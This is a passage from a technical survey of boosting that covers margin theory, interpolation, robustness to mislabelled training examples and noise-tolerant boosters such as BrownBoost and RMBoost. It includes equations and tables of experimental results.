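Breiman's result held up. But arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, even though both had the same number of leaves. Few examples meet the long chain of conditions leading to a deep leaf, so deep trees tend to overfit more. Reyzin and Schapire checked this by comparing each tree's training error with its test error. The gap was larger for arc-gv than for AdaBoost on all five data sets, for example 4.1 against 3.5 percentage points on the breast cancer data. They argued that arc-gv got its larger margins by using more complex trees, in which case the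 margin theory does not predict a lower test error.

This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths are almost equal and the gaps differ by only 0.1 points, yet arc-gv's test error is nearly double. The argument from the bounds is also weaker than it looks. In the bounds, complexity is the logarithm of the number of trees available. There are about 9.7 million shapes of tree with 16 leaves, and about 1.5 million of them have a depth of seven or less, so lifting a depth limit of seven adds less than 3 bits to the base-2 logarithm. Choosing the 15 splits adds about 138 bits, because the digit images have 196 pixels with three possible thresholds each. The measured gaps suggest that greater depth does hurt in ways this count misses, but the gaps are small.

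Some of the differences may also be noise. Each ionosphere test set had only 36 examples, so the two error rates there amount to about 1.2 and 2.8 mistakes per split.

### The same comparison with stumps

To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire switched to decision stumps, trees with a single split, which are all about equally complex. They ran 100 rounds of boosting and averaged the results over 100 trials.

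| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Average margin, AdaBoost | Average margin, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29 | 4.15 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58 | 10.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28 | 6.38 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
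| DNA splice sites | 6.79 | 7.22 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large as arc-gv's on all five, and its test error was lower on four. These results count against the minimum margin as the explanation for test error. They support the view that the whole margin distribution matters, but only weakly, because very large differences in average margin went with differences in test error of less than one percentage point. With more rounds, the two algorithms' margins and test errors converge.

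Reyzin and Schapire suggested maximising the average or the median margin instead. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *The kth, Median and Average Margin Bounds for AdaBoost*, proved a bound that depends on the median margin, but with a median margin of 0.5 and a million possible classifiers, the theorem needs about 500 million training examples. Chunhua Shen and Hanxi Li's MD-Boost sets its votes to make the average margin large and the variance of the margins small, and it often beat AdaBoost in their own tests.

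MD-Boost did less well in a larger comparison. In *Boosting Revisited*, Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025) compared it with five other methods that recompute all the votes in every round and three standard boosters on 20 data sets. They tuned each method on separate validation data and averaged over five random seeds. With stumps, MD-Boost had a mean accuracy of 78.5 percent, the lowest of the nine methods, against 79.9 for AdaBoost and 80.1 for the version of LPBoost that penalises small margins. MD-Boost was worse than AdaBoost on 13 data sets and better on six. The new method NM-Boost, which maximises the sum of the margins and gives extra weight to the negative ones, had the highest mean, 80.8 percent. Limiting the depth keeps the members' complexity comparable, but each method still picks its own stumps, so these differences do not come from the votes alone.

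### Raising every margin of a fixed set of trees

Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, removed that last difference. They ran AdaBoost, kept its trees and recomputed only the votes. If AdaBoost gives example $i$ a margin of $m_i$, their linear program looks for new vote shares $\lambda_t$ that raise every margin by at least $\xi$:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,\xi}\ \xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\sum_t\lambda_t h_t(x_i)\ge m_i+\xi\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \lambda_t\ge0,\quad \sum_t\lambda_t=1,\quad \xi\ge0 .$$

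Any summary of the margins, such as the minimum, the median or the average, then rises or stays the same. The members are identical, so the usual explanation based on their complexity does not apply.

On a credit-approval data set with 500 trees of 16 leaves, every margin rose by at least 0.03 and the equilibrium margin of Wang and colleagues also improved, but test error rose from 11.1 to 14.4 percent (23 to 30 mistakes). On the ionosphere data with 750 four-leaf trees, margins increased by a similar amount and test error fell from 6.6 to 5.7 percent (seven to six mistakes). Neither result is strong evidence alone, because the differences in the number of mistakes are so small.

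The full experiment covered 20 data sets and eight kinds of ensemble, with stumps or four-leaf trees and 250 to 1,000 members. Martinez and Gray counted 14 wins for the larger margins, 12 for AdaBoost's own votes and 134 ties. Most of the ties are uninformative because the linear program could barely change the margins, especially with stumps. The informative cases are those in which every margin rose by at least 0.01, and all of them use four-leaf trees.

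| Number of trees | Cases | Lower test error with larger margins | Higher | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 750 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A split of nine cases to seven is no evidence of a benefit. Most of the test sets are small, and the ensembles of different sizes share their data, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected. The clearest case is TwoNorm, an artificial problem with 3,000 test points, where the larger margins raised the test error at every ensemble size, for example from 5.9 to 6.6 percent with 1,000 trees. These results don't contradict the bounds, which give no useful guarantee for training sets of a few hundred examples, but they cast doubt on the rule of thumb that larger margins mean lower error when all else is equal.

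However, the new votes also averaged over fewer trees, which might itself raise the error. Solutions of linear programs tend to be sparse, and the new votes used only 94 of the 500 trees in the credit example and 90 of the 750 in the ionosphere example.

### Gradient boosters with small margins

In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the slope of a loss function and returns numbers instead of labels. To compute margins, one divides each tree's outputs by the largest output and multiplies the tree's weight in the vote by the same number. In 2020, Grønlund and colleagues computed LightGBM's margins this way and compared LightGBM with AdaBoost after 200 rounds. Both methods used trees with the same number of leaves, such as 256 on the forest data.

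| Data set | Examples | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, LightGBM | Mean margin, AdaBoost | Mean margin, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 495,141 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.170 | 0.028 |
| Boone (particle physics) | 65,032 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.311 | 0.082 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 2,000,000 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 0.075 | 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 0.148 | 0.142 |

On the three large data sets, LightGBM's mean margin was about a quarter of AdaBoost's or less, yet its test error was lower. The test sets were half of the data, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Reyzin and Schapire's explanation doesn't account for it either, because LightGBM's trees were slightly deeper than AdaBoost's.

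Grønlund and colleagues attribute the small margins to the trees' outputs. On the forest data, only about one output in 5,000 had an absolute value above 0.95, and most were close to zero. Suppose all trees have equal weight, the first classifies an example correctly with an output of 1, and every later tree outputs 0 for it. After $t$ rounds the example's margin is $1/t$, although no tree's output favored the wrong class.

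Their refined bound allows for this. The older bounds contain the factor $1/\theta^2$, which reflects how many randomly drawn members one needs to imitate the full vote. If most members give nearly the same output as the full vote, fewer draws are enough. So the new bound replaces $1/\theta^2$ by roughly

$$\max\Big(\frac{M}{\theta^2},\ \frac1\theta\Big),$$

where $M$ is an average, weighted towards the worst examples, of the squared difference between a member's output and the full vote. On the forest data $M$ is 0.97 for AdaBoost, whose members always answer $+1$ or $-1$, and 0.025 for LightGBM. With $\theta$ set to the mean margin, the old factor is 35 for AdaBoost and about 1,280 for LightGBM, while the new one is 34 and 36.

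The refined bound removes the contradiction on these data sets. Grønlund and colleagues formulated it after seeing the small outputs, and they do not present the match as final proof. The experiment shows that margins are a poor guide for comparing algorithms whose members return different kinds of output.

### Averaging classifiers that fit every example

*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) explains boosting's success without margins. A classifier interpolates if it classifies every training example correctly. Wyner and colleagues argue that interpolation can limit the damage from training labels that are untypical of their surroundings, although statisticians usually expect interpolating classifiers to overfit because some such labels are inevitable. A simple rule, such as a straight boundary, may shift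 everywhere to accommodate one odd example, whereas a deep tree can cut out a thin strip around it and leave predictions elsewhere unchanged. Different trees cut different strips, so when many trees vote, only a tiny region around the odd example still gets the wrong label.

Random forests are a form of bagging with deep trees in which each split considers only a random subset of the features. They don't reweight examples, and the ensemble as a whole doesn't minimise any loss. Wyner and colleagues argue that AdaBoost with deep trees works in much the same way, because its vote can be written as a weighted sum of classifiers that each interpolate the training data. Breiman similarly conjectured in 2001 that late rounds of AdaBoost amount to drawing trees at random from a fixed distribution.

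Their simulations use labels unrelated to the points' positions. In two dimensions, they gave 80 of 400 evenly spread points the label $-1$ and the rest $+1$, so the best rule predicts $+1$ everywhere. Copying the label of the nearest training point, which also fits every training point, agreed with that rule on 79 percent of the square. AdaBoost with trees up to eight splits deep agreed on 87 percent after 100 rounds, and a random forest agreed on 94 percent. In 20 dimensions, with 5,000 training points and again 20 percent negative, AdaBoost misclassified 14 percent of new points as $-1$ after nine rounds, 1.75 percent after 100 and 0.08 percent after 1,000. In that run, more rounds reduced the influence of the $-1$ labels.

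The two-dimensional result is less impressive than it sounds. Trees that split halfway between neighbouring points could have limited the errors to 80 of the grid's 160,000 cells, or 0.05 percent of the square, but AdaBoost got 13 percent wrong. A rule that always answers $+1$ would also do best in both experiments, so they test how well a method ignores noise much more than how well it finds a pattern. Wyner and colleagues therefore added a problem in which the label depends on whether a point lies inside a circle, with 10 percent of the labels random exceptions. AdaBoost and random forests both had an error of about 13 percent, compared with 18 percent for a pruned tree and 20 percent for the nearest-neighbour rule. The lowest possible error was 10 percent.

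Other experiments partly support the resulting advice to boost large trees for many rounds without stopping early. Grønlund and colleagues found that AdaBoost's error was far lower with large trees than with stumps on the forest data (3.3 against 22.4 percent) and somewhat lower on the two physics sets, but on the small diabetes set stumps did better, with 24.6 against 26.8 percent. On the Higgs data, the large trees did better than stumps while still misclassifying 18 percent of the training examples, so good results don't require interpolation. Akkerman and colleagues found that with trees of depth 10, the methods that drop many trees did worse than AdaBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM. They concluded that it is best to use all the trees when they are this specialised, which fits the averaging account.

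Averaging and interpolation do not guarantee low test error, however. Schapire and colleagues had already given a counterexample in 1998, using the two constant rules and rules that give one answer at a single point and the opposite answer everywhere else. For any $n$ training examples, a vote of $2n$ such rules classifies every training example correctly but ties on every other input. The problem is visible in the training margins, which are each only $1/n$.

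They also tested whether averaging can replace reweighting. The label was $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of seven features matched it with probability 0.9. The weak learner returned the single feature that best predicted the label. A majority vote of all seven features misclassifies 0.3 percent of new examples. With 500 training examples, bagging had an error of 5.6 percent, because in most rounds the weak learner chose the features that happened to fit the sample slightly better. AdaBoost had an error of 0.6 percent. After each round, it puts half of the weight on the examples that the chosen feature got wrong, so the weak learner picks a different feature next.

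## Mislabelled training examples

Moving weight to the misclassified examples helped in the last experiment, but it does harm when an example's recorded label is wrong. A good classifier predicts the correct label, so AdaBoost counts an error and raises the example's weight, and it does so again after the next good classifier.

The update does not distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones, because an example's weight depends only on the votes of the members that disagreed with its label. If the same members disagreed with the labels of a correctly labelled example near the true border and a mislabelled one in the middle of a class, the two examples have the same weight. A later member can get the border example right by placing the border better, but it can match the wrong label only by being wrong about the surrounding inputs or cutting out a tiny region around that one point.

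### How fast wrong labels gain weight

Suppose that 1 percent of the training labels are wrong. Suppose also that every member misses all of these, as a member that follows the true pattern should, and misses 20 percent of the weight on the correct labels. If the wrong labels hold a share $q$ of the weight, the member's weighted error is $\epsilon=q+0.2(1-q)$. The update divides the weight of each missed example by $2\epsilon$, so the new share is

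$$q'=\frac{q}{2\,[\,q+0.2(1-q)\,]}.$$

| Round | Weight on the wrong labels | Member's weighted error | Member's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.208 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.219 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 11.2% | 0.290 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 27.3% | 0.418 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 35.4% | 0.483 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 37.5% | 0.500 | 0 |

All these members are equally good on the correctly labelled examples, yet their votes fall from 0.67 to almost nothing. Meanwhile, bad classifiers start to get low weighted errors. In round 8, a classifier that agrees with every wrong label and misclassifies 40 percent, by weight, of the correctly labelled examples has a weighted error of only 0.26. A weak learner that can find such a classifier will return it, and AdaBoost will give it a vote of 0.53.

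The share of total weight that mislabelled examples end up with does not depend on whether they start as 1 percent of the training set. If each member misclassifies all of them, along with a share $a$ of the weight on correctly labelled examples, their share of the total approaches $(\tfrac12-a)/(1-a)$, which is one half when $a=0$. With a tenth as many wrong labels, the weight approaches the same limit two or three rounds later.

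### Boosted, bagged and randomised trees under added noise

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured the damage from mislabelled examples on real data. He compared three ensembles of C4.5 trees: AdaBoost with up to 100 trees, bagging with 200, and 200 randomised trees, in which each split is picked at random from the 20 best at that node. On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one, and better than randomised trees on seven and worse on one.

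He then mislabelled a random 5, 10 or 20 percent of the examples in nine of the data sets. The table shows how many significant wins, losses and ties AdaBoost had on those nine.

| Added noise | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomised trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

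Mislabelling 5 percent of the training examples reversed the ranking of AdaBoost and bagging. At 20 percent, AdaBoost lost to a single tree on six of the nine data sets. These counts are rough, because Dietterich's significance test produces false positives somewhat too often and he chose data sets on which some of the methods already differed, usually in AdaBoost's favour. But neither problem is likely to explain a swing from 5–0 to 0–6 in wins and losses.

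Dietterich also tracked the weights on a medical data set called sick, where 560 of 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. This 20 percent of the examples quickly came to hold half of the total weight, so the average mislabelled example weighed four times as much as the average correct one. The share climbs to about one half because, while the wrong labels hold less than that, a tree close to the true rule still does better than guessing, and whenever the weak learner returns such a tree, the next update raises their share again. As a result, the individual trees had an error close to 45 percent on the noisy sick data, and on another data set many trees were wrong more than half of the time.

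As the noise grew, bagging went from beating the single tree in four of nine comparisons to beating it in seven. Dietterich suggests, without testing it, that this is because each of bagging's random samples leaves out about 37 percent of the examples, including some mislabelled ones, so the trees make different mistakes, which cancel out in the vote. In contrast, randomised trees all train on every mislabelled example.

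Dietterich's results seem to conflict with the simulations of Wyner and colleagues, in which many rounds of boosting nearly erased the effect of unusual labels, but the simulated data contained no pattern that boosting could have failed to learn. Dietterich also stopped at 100 trees, and longer runs might have done somewhat better.

### A theorem about convex potentials

AdaBoost's exponential weights are an obvious possible cause of its sensitivity to mislabelled examples. LogitBoost and other boosters with gentler weights were developed partly in the hope of handling this noise better. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proved that gentler weights do not make boosting robust to label noise in the worst case. Its noise model flips each label independently with the same probability $\eta$, which is milder than most real labelling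 errors.

A convex potential is a loss $\phi$ of an example's score $z$ (its unnormalised vote for the recorded label) that is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative with $\phi'(0)<0$, and falls to zero as the score grows. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the exponential loss of AdaBoost, the logistic loss of LogitBoost and the loss of a variant called MadaBoost among the functions that fit the definition. With noise, an example's expected loss is

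$$(1-\eta)\,\phi(z)+\eta\,\phi(-z)=(1-2\eta)\,\phi(z)+\eta\,[\phi(z)+\phi(-z)].$$

The first term on the right is the clean loss, scaled down. Noise adds the bracketed term, which for a convex potential is smallest at $z=0$ and grows without limit as the score moves away from zero. This term therefore penalizes confidence and can change which vote has the lowest loss.

Long and Servedio need only four examples to show it. All four are positive, and there are two members, which return the first and the second coordinate of the input as real-valued answers. For a small number $s$, the examples are:

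- one "large margin" example at $(1,0)$
- two "penalizers", both at $(s,-s)$
- one "puller" at $(s,5s)$

The first member alone classifies all four examples correctly, but its outputs on three of them are tiny, so giving those three a high score requires a large vote $\alpha_1$. A large $\alpha_1$ also gives the large-margin example an enormous score, and its flipped copies an enormous loss. The total loss is lower if $\alpha_1$ stays small and the second member's vote $\alpha_2$ is raised instead. This adds $5s\alpha_2$ to the puller's score and subtracts only $s\alpha_2$ from each penalizer's score. Once $\alpha_2$ exceeds $\alpha_1$, the ensemble misclassifies both penalizers.

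With $s=0.01$, 10 percent noise and AdaBoost's exponential loss, the numbers come out as follows.

| Votes $\alpha_1,\ \alpha_2$ | Score, large margin | Score, each penalizer | Score, puller | Average noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13, 10.41 (lowest loss) | 1.13 | −0.09 | 0.53 | 0.864 |
| 1.17, 1.17 (lowest loss without a mistake) | 1.17 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.887 |
| 50, 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about $10^{20}$ |

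The vote with the lowest loss misclassifies half of the examples. Without noise, raising $\alpha_1$ alone would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

By the theorem, such a data set exists for every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds does not help. Setting a limit on the total vote in advance does not help either, although the error then only comes arbitrarily close to one half.

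The members here return real numbers, whereas AdaBoost's usually return $+1$ or $-1$. Long and Servedio tested the latter case on 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 binary features. The examples imitate the three roles, and a majority vote of all 21 features matches every original label. A majority vote of the first 11 features misclassifies the penalizers, which make up half of the data. They then flipped 10 percent of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost. The vote of all 21 features would have misclassified only the examples with flipped labels, so the gentler weights of LogitBoost and MadaBoost removed only a small part of the excess error.

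The theorem does not cover Freund's boost-by-majority or its successor BrownBoost, because their potentials are not convex. It also does not cover boosters that build a branching program, which is like a decision tree whose branches can merge again. Long and Servedio point out that some branching-program boosters provably tolerate random label noise at any rate below one half. Such a booster classifies all four examples above correctly if the noise rate is below 1/4. The theorem also does not rule out convex boosters that tolerate a little noise when the weak learner is good, since the counterexample has to use a smaller $s$ for some losses and noise rates than for others.

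### Whether the loss or the model is to blame

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the theorem's negative result is due to the class of models, although many later papers summarised it as "noise defeats convex boosting". The models in the theorem are linear separators, each a weighted sum of the members over the whole input space. The paper also extends the negative result to asymmetric losses, which penalise errors on the two classes differently. With these losses, the best linear separator can misclassify more than half of the clean examples.

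Then they built a booster, ModaBoost, that can add each new member to the vote on just a region $\mathcal X_t$ of the inputs:

$$H_t(x)=\begin{cases}H_{t-1}(x)+\alpha_t h_t(x)&\text{if }x\in\mathcal X_t,\\ H_{t-1}(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the region is always the whole input space, the result is an ordinary weighted vote. If it is one leaf of the current tree, the algorithm grows a decision tree. The loss and the reweighting are the same in both cases. The ordinary vote fails on the four examples, and with the square loss it fails within two rounds. The decision tree succeeds in one round because its root gives every input probability $1-\eta$ of being positive. In tests with four losses, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers always reached the best possible prediction, but linear separators fell to 50 percent accuracy once $s$ was small enough.

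For trees, the argument applies beyond this data set. If a share $p$ of the examples in a leaf is truly positive, uniform noise at rate $\eta$ changes the share labelled positive to $\eta+(1-2\eta)p$. With 20 percent noise, a 70 percent share becomes 62 percent, which is still a majority. Uniform noise below one half never changes the majority in a leaf that holds enough examples for the shares to be accurate.

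So Mansour and colleagues are right that convexity alone does not cause the failure. Long and Servedio had hinted at this when they noted that functions from a rich enough class can have equally low confidence on every example, so that all errors incur the same loss. But the reply is less reassuring for users of boosting than it may seem. The four examples are all positive, so any model that can give a constant answer classifies them correctly. The analysis also assumes that the training set covers the whole domain, so it does not address test error. In the tree case, ModaBoost boosts a single tree, whereas AdaBoost normally takes a vote over many trees, which is again a linear separator, with trees as its base classifiers. Dietterich's experiments with label noise tested such votes, and the boosted trees did worse than a single tree.

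### Capping the weight

If wrong labels do damage by collecting weight, the simplest remedy is a limit on what one example can collect. Gunnar Rätsch, Takashi Onoda and Klaus-Robert Müller proposed soft margins for AdaBoost in 2001, which let an example fall short of the required margin at a price. The effect on the weights is easiest to see in LPBoost, whose penalised version solves

$$\max_{\lambda,\theta,\xi}\ \theta-C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\lambda_j\ge\theta-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0,\quad \lambda_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_j=1 .$$

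The weight $d_i$ of an example is the gain in the objective per unit that its constraint is relaxed. Relaxing the constraint carries a penalty of $C$ per unit, so no weight can exceed $C$. With 1,000 examples and $C=0.01$, at least 100 examples have to share the total weight, so 20 wrong labels hold at most a fifth of it. This cap need not hurt performance much on clean data. In the comparison by Akkerman and colleagues, the penalised LPBoost did about as well as AdaBoost with stumps.

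MadaBoost caps the raw weight instead. Its loss is $1-z$ for scores up to zero and $e^{-z}$ above, so the raw weight of an example is

$$w(z)=\min(1,\,e^{-z}).$$

MadaBoost never raises an example's raw weight above its starting value of 1, but the example's share of the total weight can still grow as the weights of other examples shrink. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and have negative scores, and the other 900 have reached a score of 3. The mislabelled examples have a total raw weight of 100 and the others about 45, so the mislabelled examples have 69 percent of the total weight. This helps explain why MadaBoost did only a little better than AdaBoost in Long and Servedio's experiment.

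Rocco Servedio's SmoothBoost, from 2003, also keeps every raw weight at or below 1, but it stops once the average raw weight falls below a chosen level $\kappa$. Until then, no example can hold more than $1/(\kappa n)$ of the total weight. With $\kappa=0.2$, it would stop before reaching the weights in the example above, where the average is 0.145. However, SmoothBoost can leave up to a share $\kappa$ of the training examples misclassified, whether they are mislabelled or merely hard. Long and Servedio note that smooth boosters tolerate even malicious noise, where an adversary corrupts the examples, at rates that depend on how good the weak learner is.

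### Letting the weight level off or fall again

Under logistic loss, the weight of a misclassified example levels off at twice the weight of an example on the decision boundary. This is also a cap on the raw weight, and the theorem applies to it in the same way.

BrownBoost, which Freund published in 2001, goes further and gives up on examples that stay wrong for too long. It runs against a clock. The user sets a total time $c$, each new member uses up some of it, and training ends when none is left. With time $s$ remaining, an example with score $z$ has the raw weight

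$$w(z)=e^{-(z+s)^2/c}.$$

The weight is largest at a score of $-s$. An example with a lower score is unlikely to be classified correctly in the time left, so its weight drops. A smaller $c$ makes BrownBoost give up on more examples. Freund's later RobustBoost uses a similar clock but tries to get as many examples as possible above a chosen margin, instead of just classifying them correctly.

The sigmoid potential $\phi(z)=1/(1+e^z)$ is a simpler non-convex choice, and its weights also decrease as the score moves away from zero in either direction. Since $\phi(z)+\phi(-z)=1$ for every score, the extra term in the noisy loss above is a constant, so random label flips do not change which vote has the lowest expected loss. The table compares the weights, with the sigmoid scaled to 1 at a score of zero and BrownBoost's total time set to 4.

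| Score | MadaBoost | Sigmoid | BrownBoost, 3 units of time left | BrownBoost, 1 unit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.37 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Early in the run, BrownBoost still gives a lot of weight to an example with a score of −3, but near the end it concentrates the weight on examples whose predictions one more member could correct.

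The drawback is that a correctly labelled example that only a late member of the ensemble would classify correctly looks the same as a mislabelled one. The user also has to guess in advance how much error to accept. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost coped with random noise, and offers a heuristic for choosing its parameters automatically.

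*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) compares several of these methods on eight public data sets of 540 to 1,055 examples, over 100 random splits each. Random noise flips each training label with the same probability. For adversarial noise, the paper trains LogitBoost on the clean labels and then flips the labels of the examples with the largest margins, where a wrong label does the most harm. The table gives the mean test error on clean data and the average rise in error under noise, in percentage points.

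| Method | Weight of an example missed many times | Clean error | Rise, 10% random | Rise, 20% random | Rise, 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | grows exponentially | 18.3 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| LogitBoost | levels off | 18.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| RobustBoost | falls again | 19.5 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 15.2 |
| BrownBoost | falls again | 19.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| XGBoost, quadratic loss | grows linearly | 21.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 9.4 |

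The methods' ranking on clean data is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking under noise. BrownBoost beats AdaBoost by 2.4 points at 20 percent random noise but trails it by 1.6 points on clean data. All methods ran with default settings, which probably hurt BrownBoost and RobustBoost most, because their settings should reflect the expected noise.

The quadratic loss $(1-z)^2$ gives an example more weight each time it is misclassified. It also penalizes high scores on correctly labelled examples, even when the data has no noise. For large samples, randomly flipping labels does not change the best vote under this loss. However, its error on the credit data was 22 percent, compared with 14 percent for AdaBoost.

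Another approach uses an example's neighbours, as well as its own misclassification, to judge whether its label is wrong. *GAdaBoost* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Rob_SAMME. If the newest classifier gets an unusually large share of an example's nearest neighbours wrong, Rob_SAMME treats the example as noise and stops raising its weight. Finding every example's neighbours is slow, and the result depends on how many neighbours the method uses. It may also miss a lone wrong label whose neighbours are all classified correctly. The paper's own method groups nearby examples into balls and gives each ball its majority label before boosting starts, so that a few wrong labels do not influence the reweighting.

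### Minimax boosting

Mazuelas and Álvarez's own method, RMBoost, does not start from a loss on each example. It looks for the classification rule with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that roughly agree with the training data. Agreement means that for every available member $h$, the average of $y\,h(x)$ differs from its training average by at most $\lambda$, which they set to $1/\sqrt n$. They proved that this problem is equivalent to choosing votes $\mu$ that solve

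$$\min_\mu\ \frac12-\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,h(x_i)\!\cdot\!\mu+\lambda\|\mu\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\tfrac12\le h(x)\!\cdot\!\mu\le\tfrac12\ \text{ for every } x,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of all members' answers and $\|\mu\|_1$ is the total size of the votes. RMBoost therefore maximises the average score, with a limit on every single score. For given votes, a flipped label can change the objective by at most $1/n$, however confident the vote is.

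Like LPBoost, RMBoost adds one member per round, solves a linear program and takes the next weights from the solution. An example whose score lies strictly between the limits has weight $1/n$, however many members misclassified it. When the score reaches the limit on the side of the recorded label, the weight falls and can become negative, in which case the next member trains on the opposite label. At the other limit, the weight rises to keep the score from going lower. Repeated misclassification therefore does not by itself raise an example's weight, but the weight can still rise if nearly all members predict the opposite label.

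The guarantee compares the learned votes $\mu$ with the votes $\mu_0$ that RMBoost would choose given unlimited clean data. Let $P$ be the probability that a training label is wrong, and $V$ the variance of that probability across examples. If $P<1/2$, the error $R$ satisfies

$$R(\mu)\le R(\mu_0)+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\big(\varepsilon_{\text{est}}+2\sqrt V+\lambda\big)\|\mu-\mu_0\|_1}{1-2P},$$

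where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ measures how far the solver is from the optimum and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ how far training averages are from their true values. For random noise $V$ is zero, and the remaining terms shrink as the data grow, so the noise does no lasting harm. For noise of any other kind, a second version of the bound replaces $2\sqrt V$ with $2P$ and drops the division. If an adversary flips 10 percent of the labels, the extra error is then at most 0.2 times the distance between the two votes, plus the terms for estimation and optimisation.

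This guarantee covers more kinds of noise than the earlier ones, which mostly assumed random flips and unlimited data. But it is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 examples and members of VC dimension 10, the general bound on $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is about 0.7, which is too large to be useful unless the two votes are very close. The guarantee also applies to a randomised rule, which picks a label with a probability that depends on the score. The experiments use the sign of the vote, whose error the theory limits only to twice that of the randomised rule.

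The table gives the test errors in percent, AdaBoost first and RMBoost second.

| Data set | No noise | 10% random | 20% random | 10% adversarial | 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 20 / 22 | 22 / 22 | 25 / 25 | 26 / 25 | 30 / 27 |
| German credit | 24 / 27 | 30 / 27 | 34 / 29 | 34 / 27 | 43 / 31 |
| Blood transfusion | 24 / 20 | 27 / 22 | 30 / 27 | 32 / 26 | 37 / 34 |
| Credit | 14 / 14 | 18 / 16 | 24 / 16 | 22 / 19 | 32 / 20 |
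| Diabetes | 27 / 26 | 31 / 27 | 34 / 28 | 36 / 22 | 46 / 29 |
| Raisin | 15 / 12 | 19 / 14 | 24 / 18 | 23 / 16 | 33 / 23 |
| QSAR (chemistry) | 14 / 15 | 19 / 20 | 24 / 24 | 24 / 23 | 27 / 22 |
| Climate | 8.5 / 7.5 | 12 / 9.5 | 20 / 20 | 14 / 11 | 30 / 27 |
| Mean | 18.3 / 17.9 | 22.3 / 19.7 | 26.9 / 23.4 | 26.4 / 21.1 | 34.8 / 26.6 |

Without noise, AdaBoost and RMBoost performed about equally well, with the best and second-best average ranks of the nine methods compared. With 10 percent random noise, RMBoost did better than AdaBoost on six data sets and worse on one. Under adversarial noise, it did better on all eight.

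Some of these results may be unreliable. RMBoost's error on the diabetes data is lower with 10 percent adversarial noise (22 percent) than with clean labels (26 percent), which is hard to explain except by chance or an unusual setting. The test sets hold only 54 to 106 examples, and the standard deviations across splits are mostly between 2 and 6 points. In Mazuelas and Álvarez's separate summary, RMBoost's error rises by an average of 4.1 points at 20 percent random noise, but the errors in the table imply a rise of 5.4. Both figures are well below AdaBoost's 8.8.

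The gap is much smaller on larger samples. With 5,000 training examples from each of three large data sets, two from particle physics (Susy and Higgs) and one on forest cover, AdaBoost's errors at 20 percent random noise were 26 percent on Susy, 37 on Higgs and 24 on forest cover, against 24, 36 and 23 for RMBoost. At 10 percent adversarial noise, the two methods' errors differed by at most one point. On the clean versions, AdaBoost was two points better on Higgs and forest cover and one point worse on Susy. RMBoost has to solve a linear program in every round, and the computation it needs grows faster with the number of examples than AdaBoost's.

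## Guarantees for boosting against perturbed inputs

All the example weights so far depend on how the members classify the unmodified training inputs. An attacker changes an input after training, and the members' vote on the changed input can be quite different. AdaBoost therefore gives little weight to examples like the earlier one, which lies just above a threshold shared by five members, even though a tiny change to the input reverses the whole vote.

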